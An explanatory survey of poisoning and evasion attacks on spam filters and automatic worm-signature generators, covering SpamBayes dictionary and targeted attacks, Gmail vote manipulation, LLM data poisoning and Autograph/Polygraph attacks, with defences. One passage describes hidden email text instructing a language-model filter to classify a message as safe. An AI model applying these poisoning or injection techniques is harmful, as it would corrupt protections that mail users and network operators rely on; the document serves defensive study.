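The experiments used the TREC 2005 collection, which is based on emails from the energy company Enron and has 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages. Nelson and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, added attack messages and measured how the filter classified ham it had not trained on.

Nelson and colleagues compared three attacks. One used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The third was a simulated attack containing every possible word, which quickly made the filter label all ham as spam. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify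 36% of ham. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point.

The 1% refers to the number of messages, but each attack message was very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of them, about 2% of the mail, contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set if they used the Usenet list, and 7 times as many if they used the dictionary. Each attack message was therefore more than 300 times as long as the average message in the collection. An operator who checked message sizes would notice them, but might miss them by only counting messages.

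### Blocking one message

The targeted attack needs far fewer words. For each run, Nelson and colleagues picked a legitimate message from the collection and simulated an attacker who correctly guesses each of its words with a fixed probability. The attacker then sends spam containing the guessed words. Someone who wants to block a competitor's bid, for example, could use the names of the competitor's products and staff.

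With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. This figure is rough because there were only 20 targets. The attack's size relative to the mailbox is also unclear. The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but it also gives the mailbox size as 5,000 messages, which would make them 6%.

The attack can succeed with so few correct guesses because it sharply raises the spam scores of the words the attacker guesses and only slightly lowers the scores of the others. Those scores fall because there is now more spam without those words. In the 10,000-message example above, the score of a word found in 20 ham and 2 spam messages falls from 0.091 to 0.089 if the 101 attack messages leave it out.

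The number of attack messages needed is less certain. When the attacker guessed half of the words and sent 100 messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Barreno reran the experiment for his thesis, using 200 runs, and reported nearly 100% for an attack of the same relative size. He made sure that the headers of each attack message correctly described its body, which may explain some of the difference.

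### Two defences and where they fail

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter trains on it. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains one small filter with the new message and one without, and compares their errors on the test messages. It does this five times and rejects the new message if including it adds too many errors on average.

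Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack. Each attack message reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is not very wide, and Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. An attacker might get below the cut-off by spreading the dictionary over many shorter messages. The defence also requires training at least five extra filters for every incoming message, though they are small.

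RONI failed against targeted attacks because it measures harm to mail the user already has, while the attacker targets a message that has not yet arrived. A few product names from a competitor's bid may not appear in any of the 50 test messages, so the attack email looks harmless.

The second defence lets the filter train on everything and moves the thresholds instead. The idea is that an attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so the two might still be separable at a higher level. SpamBayes trains on half of the mail and scores the other half. For any possible threshold $t$, it then computes

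$$g(t)=\frac{\text{spam scoring below }t}{\text{spam scoring below }t+\text{ham scoring above }t}.$$

The function $g$ is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of $t$, and it rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ increases. One version sets the lower threshold where $g$ is 0.05 and the upper one where $g$ is 0.95. Another uses 0.10 and 0.90.

Under the dictionary attacks, the filter with moving thresholds never labeled ham as spam, and it labeled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it also labeled almost all of the spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail. The user no longer loses legitimate mail but has to sort the spam by hand, which is close to what the spammer wanted.

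The table of word scores suggests why moving the thresholds does not fully solve the problem. The attack raises the scores of rare words much more than those of common ones, so a legitimate message full of unusual words can end up with a higher score than spam written in everyday language. No threshold can then put both on the right side. Moving the thresholds would work perfectly if the attack raised every message's score without changing their order.

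### Whether spammers would bother

Two years before these experiments, the programmer John Graham-Cumming reviewed the published evidence on poisoning in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). He concluded that it was real but "either impractical or defeatable". He also noticed that opinions tended to follow business interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while a company with a Bayesian filter claimed that it had little effect.

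His own test used a different method from the dictionary attack and had the opposite aim, to get spam delivered. He trained a naive Bayes filter on a public collection and ran 10,075 of his own messages through it. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label. He mixed the real messages with spams that each consisted of a genuine spam header and one random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE". Each of these spams increases the total amount of spam without adding to the count of any real spam word, so every real spam word looks slightly rarer in spam.

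The attack had a small effect for the effort it took. Sending 341,700 extra messages raised the number of spams delivered from about 7 to 101, out of 3,417. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. An operator could stop the attack by deleting rarely seen words from the filter's database, or by not training on every message.

These numbers are weak evidence about the dictionary attack. Graham-Cumming's spammer weakens all spam words at once by diluting them. Nelson's attacker instead adds directly to the spam counts of the words in the victim's mail, and can do a lot of damage with 101 messages. Graham-Cumming also cites Lowd and Meek's finding that retraining still worked on poisoned mail, but their messages had at most 100 added words each, and those words were meant to get the spam delivered.

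The review does include one attack similar to the dictionary attack, described by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in 2004. They added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. The share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. One remedy they proposed was to ignore common words when classifying messages. That may help against a short list of common words, but a whole dictionary also contains rare words, which are the easiest to corrupt.

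When Nelson's paper appeared, Justin Mason told the SpamBayes mailing list that the attack was very similar to the 2004 one, and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since (Mason 2008, *interesting paper*). He thought RONI might be worth adding to SpamBayes anyway, and also suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message. This could be quite effective against a dictionary attack. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 10,000 messages instead of 101 to get every word of the 98,568-word dictionary into the training mail 101 times. The limit would do nothing against a targeted attack, which needs only the words of one message.

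One possible reason for the lack of real attacks is that a spammer gains too little to justify the effort, since every other spammer also benefits if a user gives up on the filter. The company that wants to hide a competitor's bid doesn't have this problem, and its attack would be harder for anyone else to notice, so Mason's observation is weaker evidence about targeted attacks.

### Poison that passes the checks

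RONI is one of several defences that try to clean the training data before the system learns from it. Most of the others look for examples that seem out of place. Nelson's attacker did not try to hide the dictionary messages, so they would be easy to spot this way. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked what happens when the attacker designs the poison to get past such checks.

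They considered checks such as how far an example lies from its nearest neighbours, how far it lies from its class average, and how badly the model fits it. An attacker can plan for each one. For instance, poisoned examples that lie close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so none looks isolated.

Koh and colleagues tested their attacks on a linear support vector machine, a classifier that weights each word and adds up the results. With the defences in place, poison equal to 3% of the training data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The attacks assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system and its data, whereas a dictionary attacker only needs to know which language the victim reads. They are also weaker when the attacker does not know which messages the test will use. The 24% error rate is therefore closer to a worst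 case than to what an ordinary spammer could achieve, but it shows that a defence that catches crude poison may miss carefully designed poison.

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) shows that an attacker may not have to write any messages. In an experiment on a spam model trained on 979 text messages, deleting or duplicating 10 of them, about 1%, was enough to achieve the attack's aim for the word "send". The attacker needs access to the stored training data, which someone who can only send messages does not have.

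Other recent work raises doubts about how researchers report an attack's size and success. For SpamBayes, a percentage is a sensible measure of size because, by the formula above, a mailbox with ten times as much spam needs ten times as many attack messages to neutralise the same word. Language models seem to behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the models were fine-tuned (trained further) on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The experiments did not involve spam filters, but if a filter built on a language model behaved the same way, collecting more clean mail would do little to protect it, and an attack making up less than 0.1% of the mail could succeed.

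Average success rates can also mislead, because they hide how much targets differ. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 targeted attacks on an image classifier, trying to make it mislabel 100 pictures of planes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Pictures that the classifier recognised easily were generally harder to attack.

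If email is similar, Nelson's 60% may combine some messages that almost any attack would block with others that are fairly safe. A message that already scores close to the unsure range needs only a small increase to enter it. Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders identify the most vulnerable items in advance and protect those first. A mail operator can't do quite the same, because the message at risk has not been sent yet, but it could check past mail for senders whose messages often score close to the threshold.

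In its 2025 guidance, NIST distinguishes indiscriminate from targeted poisoning, much as the SpamBayes experiments did. Operators can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning by monitoring the system's error rates, because it raises them sharply. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Its recommendations include controlling who has access to the training data, which is hard to do for a spam filter because it has to learn from mail that strangers send.

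Nelson and colleagues also assumed that the filter learns from the attacker's messages only as spam, which is not always true. They note that if some of these messages entered the training data as ham (legitimate mail), the attacker could mount more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox. Wherever users supply the labels, a spammer can try this by opening accounts and reporting spam as legitimate mail.

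## Spam filtering at Gmail, where users supply the labels

Gmail relies on its users to label mail, and Google trains the spam filter partly on those labels. Users report a false negative by clicking "Report spam" on a message in the inbox, and a false positive by clicking "Not spam" on a message in the spam folder. Spammers can open Gmail accounts too, so some of the labels come from people who want the filter to fail.

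### From clicks to reputations

A few years after Gmail's launch, *The War Against Spam*, by Google employees Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described how the system used the clicks. Gmail kept a running count of spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as a domain or the internet address of a sending machine. It based these counts on both users' clicks and the filter's own decisions, and used them to calculate the source's reputation score. The clicks also served as labels for a learning algorithm that identified which features of a message indicate spam.

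In *Gmail's spam filtering*, Metro (2007) summarises an earlier paper by Taylor about the scores, which run from 0% for a source that sends only spam to 100% for one that sends none. In Metro's example, mail from senders below 5% counts as spam, mail from senders above 80% counts as legitimate, and a statistical filter judges the rest. In *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, Gmail's creator, Buchheit (2007), quotes the paper's score of 98.2 for eBay, which was high enough for Gmail to whitelist eBay's mail.

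Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the share of a sender's messages that count as legitimate. A spammer who sends 10,000 messages, all of which the filter counts as spam, has a score of 0%. If accounts that the spammer controls mark 600 of them as "not spam", the score rises to 6%. The spammer's mail then goes to the statistical filter, where added words and other disguises might work. To get past the 80% mark, the spammer would need more than 8,000 "not spam" votes.

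Honest users do little to outvote the spammer because, according to Taylor and colleagues, many rarely or never use the buttons and a large number hardly ever look in their spam folder. The lack of reports also makes it hard to choose training data. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies go unreported, and a careless operator would train the filter on them as ham. Google used several heuristics to avoid this.

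Sparse voting can hurt legitimate senders as well. In a passage that Buchheit quotes, Taylor argues that domains with a score near zero must be sending spam, because users would otherwise have marked their messages as not spam. The absence of such corrections is weak evidence if few users open the spam folder. The filter's own decisions also count towards the score, so a sender whose mail goes to spam by mistake may keep a bad reputation because of that mistake.

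### Spammers who vote for their own mail

Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers over this kind of voting in 2010. Microsoft alleged that the group had opened millions of accounts on Hotmail, its email service, and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*).

Other spammers used bots and stolen accounts to cast false votes. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that the false votes let spammers' machines keep sending for longer. They used clustering to identify 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have taken over, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. At that rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them. These errors would do much less harm if the provider only ignored the accounts'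 votes than if it closed the accounts.

Ordinary marketers are also tempted to manipulate the labels. In *Beware the TINS Army*, the email consultant laura (2010) mentions a client who thought that organising mass "this is not spam" clicks would solve its delivery problems.

Bursztein (2018), a Google researcher, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how many false reports they involved or how much spam got through, and outsiders cannot check without Gmail's records of users' reports.

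Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data. If an attacker has 1,000 accounts and each reports 1,000 messages, a million false labels enter the training data. A limit of 10 reports per account would cut that to 10,000, and the attacker would need 100,000 accounts to get back to a million. Accounts are for sale on underground forums, so the limit makes the attack more expensive but not impossible.

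He also suggests running each newly trained classifier on the same mail as the old one to see how far their decisions differ. The new one would be released only if it also correctly classified a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. The fixed set resembles the RONI defence for SpamBayes and probably has the same weakness, since it cannot include campaigns that have not started. Comparing each version only with the previous one could also miss an attacker who shifts the filter gradually.

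### Making misspellings less useful

An operator can make each disguise less effective, so that a spammer has to change more of the message to get it delivered. Lowering the spam threshold instead would also block more legitimate mail.

Most text classifiers first split a message into words or word fragments from a fixed list. A misspelling such as "v1agra" is not on the list, so the classifier receives an unknown word or a few uninformative fragments. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, built a text encoder that needs no list:

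1. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each one as a 24-digit binary number, which gives 384 digits.
2. A small neural network turns the digits into 256 numbers that represent the word.
3. The spam classifier works with those numbers instead of the word itself.

The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages. They paired versions of the same word, most of them with typos added, and trained the network to assign similar numbers to both versions in a pair. "V1agra" should therefore get numbers close to those for "viagra".

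They then tested the encoder in a news article classifier, using three automated attacks that alter individual characters. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time against a classifier with SentencePiece, a widely used encoder, and 45% of the time against one with RETVec. RETVec was least effective against deleted letters.

Google (2023) announced that switching Gmail's spam classifier to RETVec had improved its detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut its use of Google's AI chips by 83%. Bursztein and colleagues report that the 38% is the reduction in missed spam at a false-positive rate of 0.80%, where the share of spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points. Out of 10,000 spam messages, the older version therefore missed about 134 and the new one about 83.

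Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, according to Kumaran (2023) in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, and half a percent of that is still about 75 million.

All of these figures come from Google. The before-and-after test used a fixed set of messages, so it does not show how spammers reacted once misspellings became less effective. Spammers could switch to synonyms, which RETVec does not address because they are different words, correctly spelled.

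### Rules for bulk senders

Google has also changed what senders must do before it will deliver their mail. The rules that Kumaran announced in October 2023 apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. They rely on three technical standards:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that ties a message to a domain.
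- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the owner publish a policy for messages that fail, which can ask receivers to reject them, treat them as suspicious or do nothing.

Bulk senders must use all three and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* also tells them to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints per 5,000 messages.

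Spammers can authenticate domains of their own, so authentication does not show that a message is wanted. According to Metro's summary, about 40% of the spam Gmail received in 2006 could already pass some form of authentication. But authentication makes a bad reputation harder to escape, because complaints count against a domain that the sender has proved it controls. A spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to get another domain and build up its record.

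The rules can also make authentication more informative by leading more honest senders to authenticate their mail. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing emails and less than half of legitimate ones passed DMARC in business mail from 2020 and 2021. Failing the check therefore multiplied the odds that an email was phishing by less than 1.8 (89.6% divided by more than 50%). If 95% of legitimate mail passed and the pass rate for phishing stayed the same, failing would multiply those odds by about 18. Phishers who authenticate their mail would reduce this gain.

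Google introduced the penalties in stages. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* quotes Google's plan for the first two stages, and the FAQ gives the later ones.

| Date | What changed for senders who broke the rules |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Temporary errors on a small portion of their messages |
| April 2024 | Gradual rejection of non-compliant mail |
| June 2024 | No help from Google with delivery problems while complaints are above 0.3% |
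| November 2025 | Stricter enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections |

The penalties differ by rule. Mail that fails SPF or DKIM can bounce or go to the spam folder. A sender without a DMARC record or a one-click unsubscribe link loses only Google's help with delivery problems. A sender with too many complaints also loses that help, and its later messages are more likely to go to spam. It can get help again after its complaint rate stays below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

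Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays Google's figures on the effect. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. These figures show that senders changed their behavior, but they do not measure how much spam reached inboxes. Some of the missing messages may have been legitimate mail that now arrives authenticated.

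Outsiders can check part of this, because DMARC policies are public. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* reports daily scans of a list of the million most popular domains, which show a clear jump in the number with a DMARC record when the rules came in. But the most common record requests no action on mail that fails the check. In July 2026, only 46.9% of the domains with a record asked receivers to act on all such mail, down slightly from the previous month.

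Google requires only that a record exist, so publishing an empty policy is a best response for a sender who wants its mail delivered with the least work. The sender's own messages must still pass authentication, but a sender with an empty policy isn't asking anyone to block forgeries of its domain.

### What honest senders pay

In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 36.9% of senders did not know about the new requirements, although most bulk senders did. A shop that sends 5,000 messages in a single day, perhaps for a Christmas sale, permanently counts as a bulk sender.

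Small independent mail servers may have the hardest time. Berezin writes that anyone who sets up a new one in 2026 will struggle to get its mail accepted at scale. The share of popular domains with mail that run their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, when Google and Microsoft together received mail for 38.6% of these domains. Most of that period was before the 2024 rules, so the rules cannot be the main cause of the decline, but they add to the work of running a server.

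Bursztein warns that attackers will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users, for example to hurt a competitor. If a shop emails its newsletter to 5,000 subscribers, a rival could bring it to the 0.3% complaint limit by subscribing from 15 accounts and reporting it as spam from each, unless Google detected and discounted the complaints.

### Spam written by language models

Spammers have taken up language models quickly. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated how much malicious email was written by language models, using data from February 2022 to April 2025.

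Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 a detector attributed 51% of spam to AI, along with 14% of business email compromise, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. No one can know for certain whether a person wrote a particular email, so the researchers measured the detector's error rate using emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They assumed that people had written those emails and counted any the detector attributed to AI as false positives.

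Barracuda's account does not give the error rate itself, but a moderate one would change the result little. If the detector flags a fraction $f$ of human-written emails and a fraction $d$ of AI-written ones, and $q$ is the fraction it flags overall, the true AI share is

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

With $q$ at 51% and $f$ at 5%, the true share is 48% if the detector catches all AI text and 54% if it catches 90%. The researchers measured false positives on emails from 2022, and people's writing may have changed since, which is harder to correct for. The study also covers only emails that Barracuda had detected, so it does not measure how many AI-written messages got through.

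The AI-written emails were more formal than those written by people and had fewer grammatical errors, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some appeared to be reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which wording gets past filters and draws more clicks. Rewording may also make it harder to recognise a campaign by clustering similar messages, one of the methods that Taylor and colleagues list for Gmail.

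AI-written spam reads better, but there is little evidence that it gets past filters more often. Barracuda considers this likely but did not measure it. In Josten and Weis's SpamAssassin tests, rewording worked much less often when messages kept their original headers. Rewording also doesn't improve a sender's reputation, so a service like Gmail, which also judges the source, should be harder to fool than a filter that sees only the text. Some models also refuse to reword spam. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 20% to 25% of Josten and Weis's requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%.

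*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested working email services with 63 phishing messages written by GPT-4o. Teesside University reports that Gmail let 86% of them through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. The test included no human-written phishing for comparison, so the results do not show whether the AI wording helped. Yahoo also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written messages as spam, so it may have been reacting to something all the test messages shared, such as an unfamiliar sender.

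Gmail's result may be consistent with Kumaran's statement that it stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, because that figure covers all the mail Gmail receives, much of which probably comes from sources with bad reputations. A few dozen new messages from a sender with no record are harder to filter.

Some spammers write text that only the filter will read. Bursztein describes one who noticed that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer added an invisible first copy full of the names of reputable domains to make the message look legitimate to the filter. If the filter is a language model, hidden text could also contain instructions, such as to classify the message as safe. An operator can defend against both by comparing what the filter reads with what the user sees, since honest senders have little reason to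 hide paragraphs of text.

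## Worm signatures written by a program that attackers can mislead

In the early 2000s, people still wrote the signatures that intrusion detectors used. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) describes the process for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable computer to the next. Network operators noticed odd traffic, compared notes, studied recorded packets by hand and published a signature for others to install, which took hours or longer. The signature could be very short. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) gives one for the Lion worm that consists of two strings of two or three bytes each. A detector using this signature blocks any traffic that contains both strings.

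### Two readings of the same packets

A correct signature doesn't help if the detector and the computer it protects interpret the same packets differently. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that every network intrusion detector then available had this flaw, because it passively watched traffic and had to infer how the receiving computer would interpret it.

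Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, distinguish three ways in which a detector can get this wrong:

- It may not handle everything that a protocol allows. A sender can split a packet into fragments, and a detector that does not put them back together will miss a string that runs across two of them.
- It may not know how the receiving computer behaves. If two packets carry different versions of the same stretch of a message, some operating systems keep the first version and others the second.
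- It may not know the layout of the network. Each packet has a limit on how many routers it can pass through, so a packet may go past the detector and expire before it reaches its destination.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial detectors, and none reassembled fragments correctly, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship.

Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and rewrites it so that only one reading is possible. If two packets carry different versions of the same stretch, the normaliser passes on only one, so it no longer matters which version the receiving computer would have used. They explain that a normaliser that removes more ambiguity has to store more about each connection, slows traffic down more and interferes more with how protocols are meant to work.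 They wanted each site to choose its own balance. Their prototype handled 100,000 packets a second in memory, which suggested to them that a faster version on an ordinary PC could keep up with a 100-megabit link, even during a flood of small packets.

### How Autograph and Polygraph write signatures

A normaliser ensures that the detector compares a signature with the right message, but someone still has to write the signature in time. Singh, Estan and colleagues concluded in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004) that worms could spread too fast for any response involving people to contain them. Kim and Karp cite a simulation in which the final share of vulnerable computers infected could stay below 50% only if patching began before 5% were infected.

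Operators could act without a signature by blocking all traffic to the port (the numbered channel) that a worm uses. For a worm that attacks web servers, however, this would shut down the web. They could also block the addresses of infected computers, but earlier research had found that blocking by content still works when it starts much later in an outbreak. Kim and Karp therefore built Autograph, a program that finds the content to block:

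1. Autograph looks for outside computers that try and fail to connect to many addresses on the network. A worm that picks addresses at random does this all the time, since many of them lead nowhere.
2. It stores what these scanners send when they do get a connection. Only this suspicious pool is used to find signatures.
3. It cuts each stored message into blocks. A block ends where a short run of bytes matches a preset pattern, so adding a byte near the start of a message leaves most later blocks unchanged.
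4. It counts how many messages contain each block and turns the most common ones into signatures, until they cover a preset share of the pool.

The method relies on the worms of the time sending almost the same bytes to every victim. Kim and Karp chose a crude test for scanners to show that Autograph could produce good signatures even if some innocent traffic entered the pool, and they report that it did so on traffic recorded at two networks. Autograph also ignores blocks that come from too few sources, and operators can give it a blacklist of content that must never become a signature.

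A polymorphic worm changes form with each copy, for example by encrypting most of its code. Its copies may share only very short strings, and a single four-byte string would also match a lot of harmless traffic. Polygraph, a system from 2005, therefore combines several such strings into a signature. This works because a worm has to send certain strings to exploit a particular program flaw, however much it varies the rest. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006), a later paper by Polygraph's designers, describes the system and its weaknesses.

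Polygraph starts with two pools of traffic, one suspicious and one innocuous. A slow but accurate detector can sort the traffic, for example by running a server under close observation and recording which messages take control of it. Polygraph then looks for strings that distinguish the pools. Its simplest learner, the conjunction learner, keeps every string that occurs in all the suspicious samples and blocks messages that contain all of those strings. Another learner, a version of naive Bayes, scores each string by how much more often it occurs in the suspicious pool, and sets the blocking threshold so that at most a chosen percentage of the innocuous pool exceeds it. This learner ignores strings that are more common in innocuous traffic, so attackers cannot evade it by adding innocent content to a message, a tactic that can work against a spam filter.

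### Signatures that block legitimate users

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack that makes Autograph block legitimate users of the network it protects. The attacker's computers first behave like scanners, so Autograph adds what they send to its pool of suspicious traffic. They then send text that is typical of legitimate requests. Because this text is now common in the pool, Autograph makes a signature from it, and the network starts blocking requests that contain it. Barreno classes this as a causative availability attack, the same class as the dictionary attack that made SpamBayes block legitimate mail.

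Chung and Mok tested the attack with requests for three pages on their department's website. They put the content of these requests and of five related pages on Autograph's blacklist, then varied Autograph's settings. In every combination of settings where the attack text was long enough to form a block, at least 8 of 10 attempts produced one or more harmful signatures. The blacklist failed because Autograph divided fragments of a request into different blocks than it did the whole request, and these new blocks were not on the list.

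One signature was enough to block the target page, and many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, the browser the researchers had used to create the requests. A polymorphic worm can make a signature generator useless, but this attack makes it block legitimate traffic until someone removes the signatures. The researchers tested the attack on recorded traffic from only two attacking computers, without the scans and worms that a live network would also receive. They expected an attacker could overcome this extra noise by using more computers.

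One defence is to compare each new signature with a record of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok thought this would take too much memory and time. They also described an attack that would pass the check, though they did not test it. Many web addresses contain dates or serial numbers, so an attacker can predict part of a request that nobody has made yet. A signature for next month's pages matches nothing in last month's traffic, so it appears to cause no false positives. In a 2007 paper, Chung and Mok presented two more advanced attacks and argued that such a check cannot stop them if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

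Chung and Mok argue that Autograph is vulnerable mainly because it does not check what a string does. It flags a computer as suspicious because of how it connects, then blocks other people's traffic because of what that computer sent. An attacker can get flagged by scanning, then choose what to send. Of the eight other systems whose published designs Chung and Mok examined, only Vigilante did not seem vulnerable. It waits until a message takes control of a program, replays the attack in isolation and identifies which properties of the message made it succeed. An ordinary web request does not take control of a program, so it cannot become a signature.

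### Strings that a worm can drop

Other researchers had shown that an attacker could mislead Polygraph by getting fake worm samples into its suspicious pool. Accurate labels would prevent this, because a detector that accepts only real attacks would keep the fake samples out. Newsome and colleagues then showed that an attacker can mislead Polygraph's conjunction learner even if every sample in the pool is a real worm.

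The worm carries strings that it does not need. Since they occur in every sample, the learner includes them in the signature. Once the signature is in use, the worm leaves out one of these strings, and its new copies no longer match. The learner needs a new sample to detect that the string was unnecessary, and by then the worm can drop another.

Suppose the exploit needs a string W, and the worm starts with three extra strings, A, B and C. The first signature requires all four.

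| Round | Strings in new copies | Signature in use | Result | Next signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, B, C | W, A, B, C | Missed | W, B, C |
| 2 | W, C | W, B, C | Missed | W, C |
| 3 | W | W, C | Missed | W |
| 4 | W | W | Blocked | W |

An attacker can make three signatures in a row useless with three extra strings, and 400 strings would do the same to about 400 signatures. The learner eventually finds the right signature because it keeps its old samples. Newsome and colleagues note that if it learned only from the latest samples, the attacker could stop it from ever finding that signature. Dalvi's simulated spammer benefited from the same kind of forgetting by the filter when it reused earlier words.

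To see how much this delay matters, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that picks addresses at random. There are $V$ = 1,000,000 vulnerable computers, and the learner monitors $L$ = 1,000 addresses. Between one sample and the next, the worm reaches about one in 1,000 of the vulnerable computers that it has not yet infected. If every signature so far has failed, the number infected after $s$ samples is therefore about

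$$V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{s}\right].$$

If Polygraph needs five samples of a polymorphic worm that carries no extra strings, the worm infects 4,990 computers, or 0.5%, before Polygraph stops it. A worm with 400 extra strings that it can drop infects 330,000, or 33%. By the same formula, monitoring ten times as many addresses would cut the 33% to about 4%.

The model gives the defender an important advantage by assuming that every new signature reaches all computers instantly. In practice, the worm would also spread freely while each of the 400 signatures was being distributed. On the other hand, the worm has to detect when a new signature is in use. Dropping a string late does it little harm, but dropping one too early wastes the string.

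A simpler version of the attack needs no such timing. Each copy of the worm includes each of $\alpha$ extra strings with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ of the strings have appeared in every sample by chance, so the signature requires them. A new copy contains all of these with probability $p^{\alpha p^s}$, and the expected false-negative rate is

$$F(s)=1-p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

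With 400 strings and $p$ = 0.995, the signature still misses 70% of copies after 100 samples and about 15% after 500. Newsome and colleagues built such a worm sample from a real web server exploit, and the rates they measured agreed with the formula. In the model of the worm's spread, this version infected up to 30.5% of the vulnerable computers, almost as many as the version that drops the strings one at a time.

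How the learner chooses its signature makes a large difference. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding strings to a signature once it matches little enough innocuous traffic, so it requires fewer unnecessary ones. With the same 400 strings and 100 samples, it missed only 5% of copies. Newsome and colleagues thought an attacker who could also insert fake samples might still force Hamsa through many rounds.

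Polygraph's naive Bayes learner resists both versions because it sets its threshold from innocuous traffic, which the extra strings do not affect. But an attacker can mislead it in another way if one type of legitimate request contains a group of strings that rarely occur elsewhere. When each copy of the worm includes a few of these strings, the learner treats them all as suspicious. The legitimate request contains the whole group, so it can score higher than the worm. The operator then has to either block those requests or let the worm through, and collecting more worm samples does not help.

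Newsome and colleagues suggest that spammers could do something similar with words from job offer letters, and that a careful user might hesitate to report such spam for fear of losing a real offer.

All of these attacks targeted research prototypes. In 2006, according to Newsome and colleagues, no automatic system for writing worm signatures was in wide use, so worm authors had no reason to try these attacks.

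### A minimum number of mistakes

Venkataraman and colleagues proved that, under common assumptions, even a better learner than Hamsa cannot avoid the problem altogether. In their model, the learner receives one message at a time, decides whether it is malicious, learns the correct answer and updates its signature. The true signature consists of $n$ strings that must all be present. For each one, the attacker can create a set of $r$ equally plausible strings, including the real one, which leaves $r^n$ possible signatures.

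To force mistakes about one necessary string, the attacker sends a message that contains half of that string's $r$ candidates, along with all the candidates for the other strings. The learner is wrong to block the message if the necessary string is in the other half, and wrong to let it through if the string is in this half. Each mistake rules out only half of the candidates, so the attacker can force $\log_2 r$ mistakes for each string, or $n\log_2 r$ in total.

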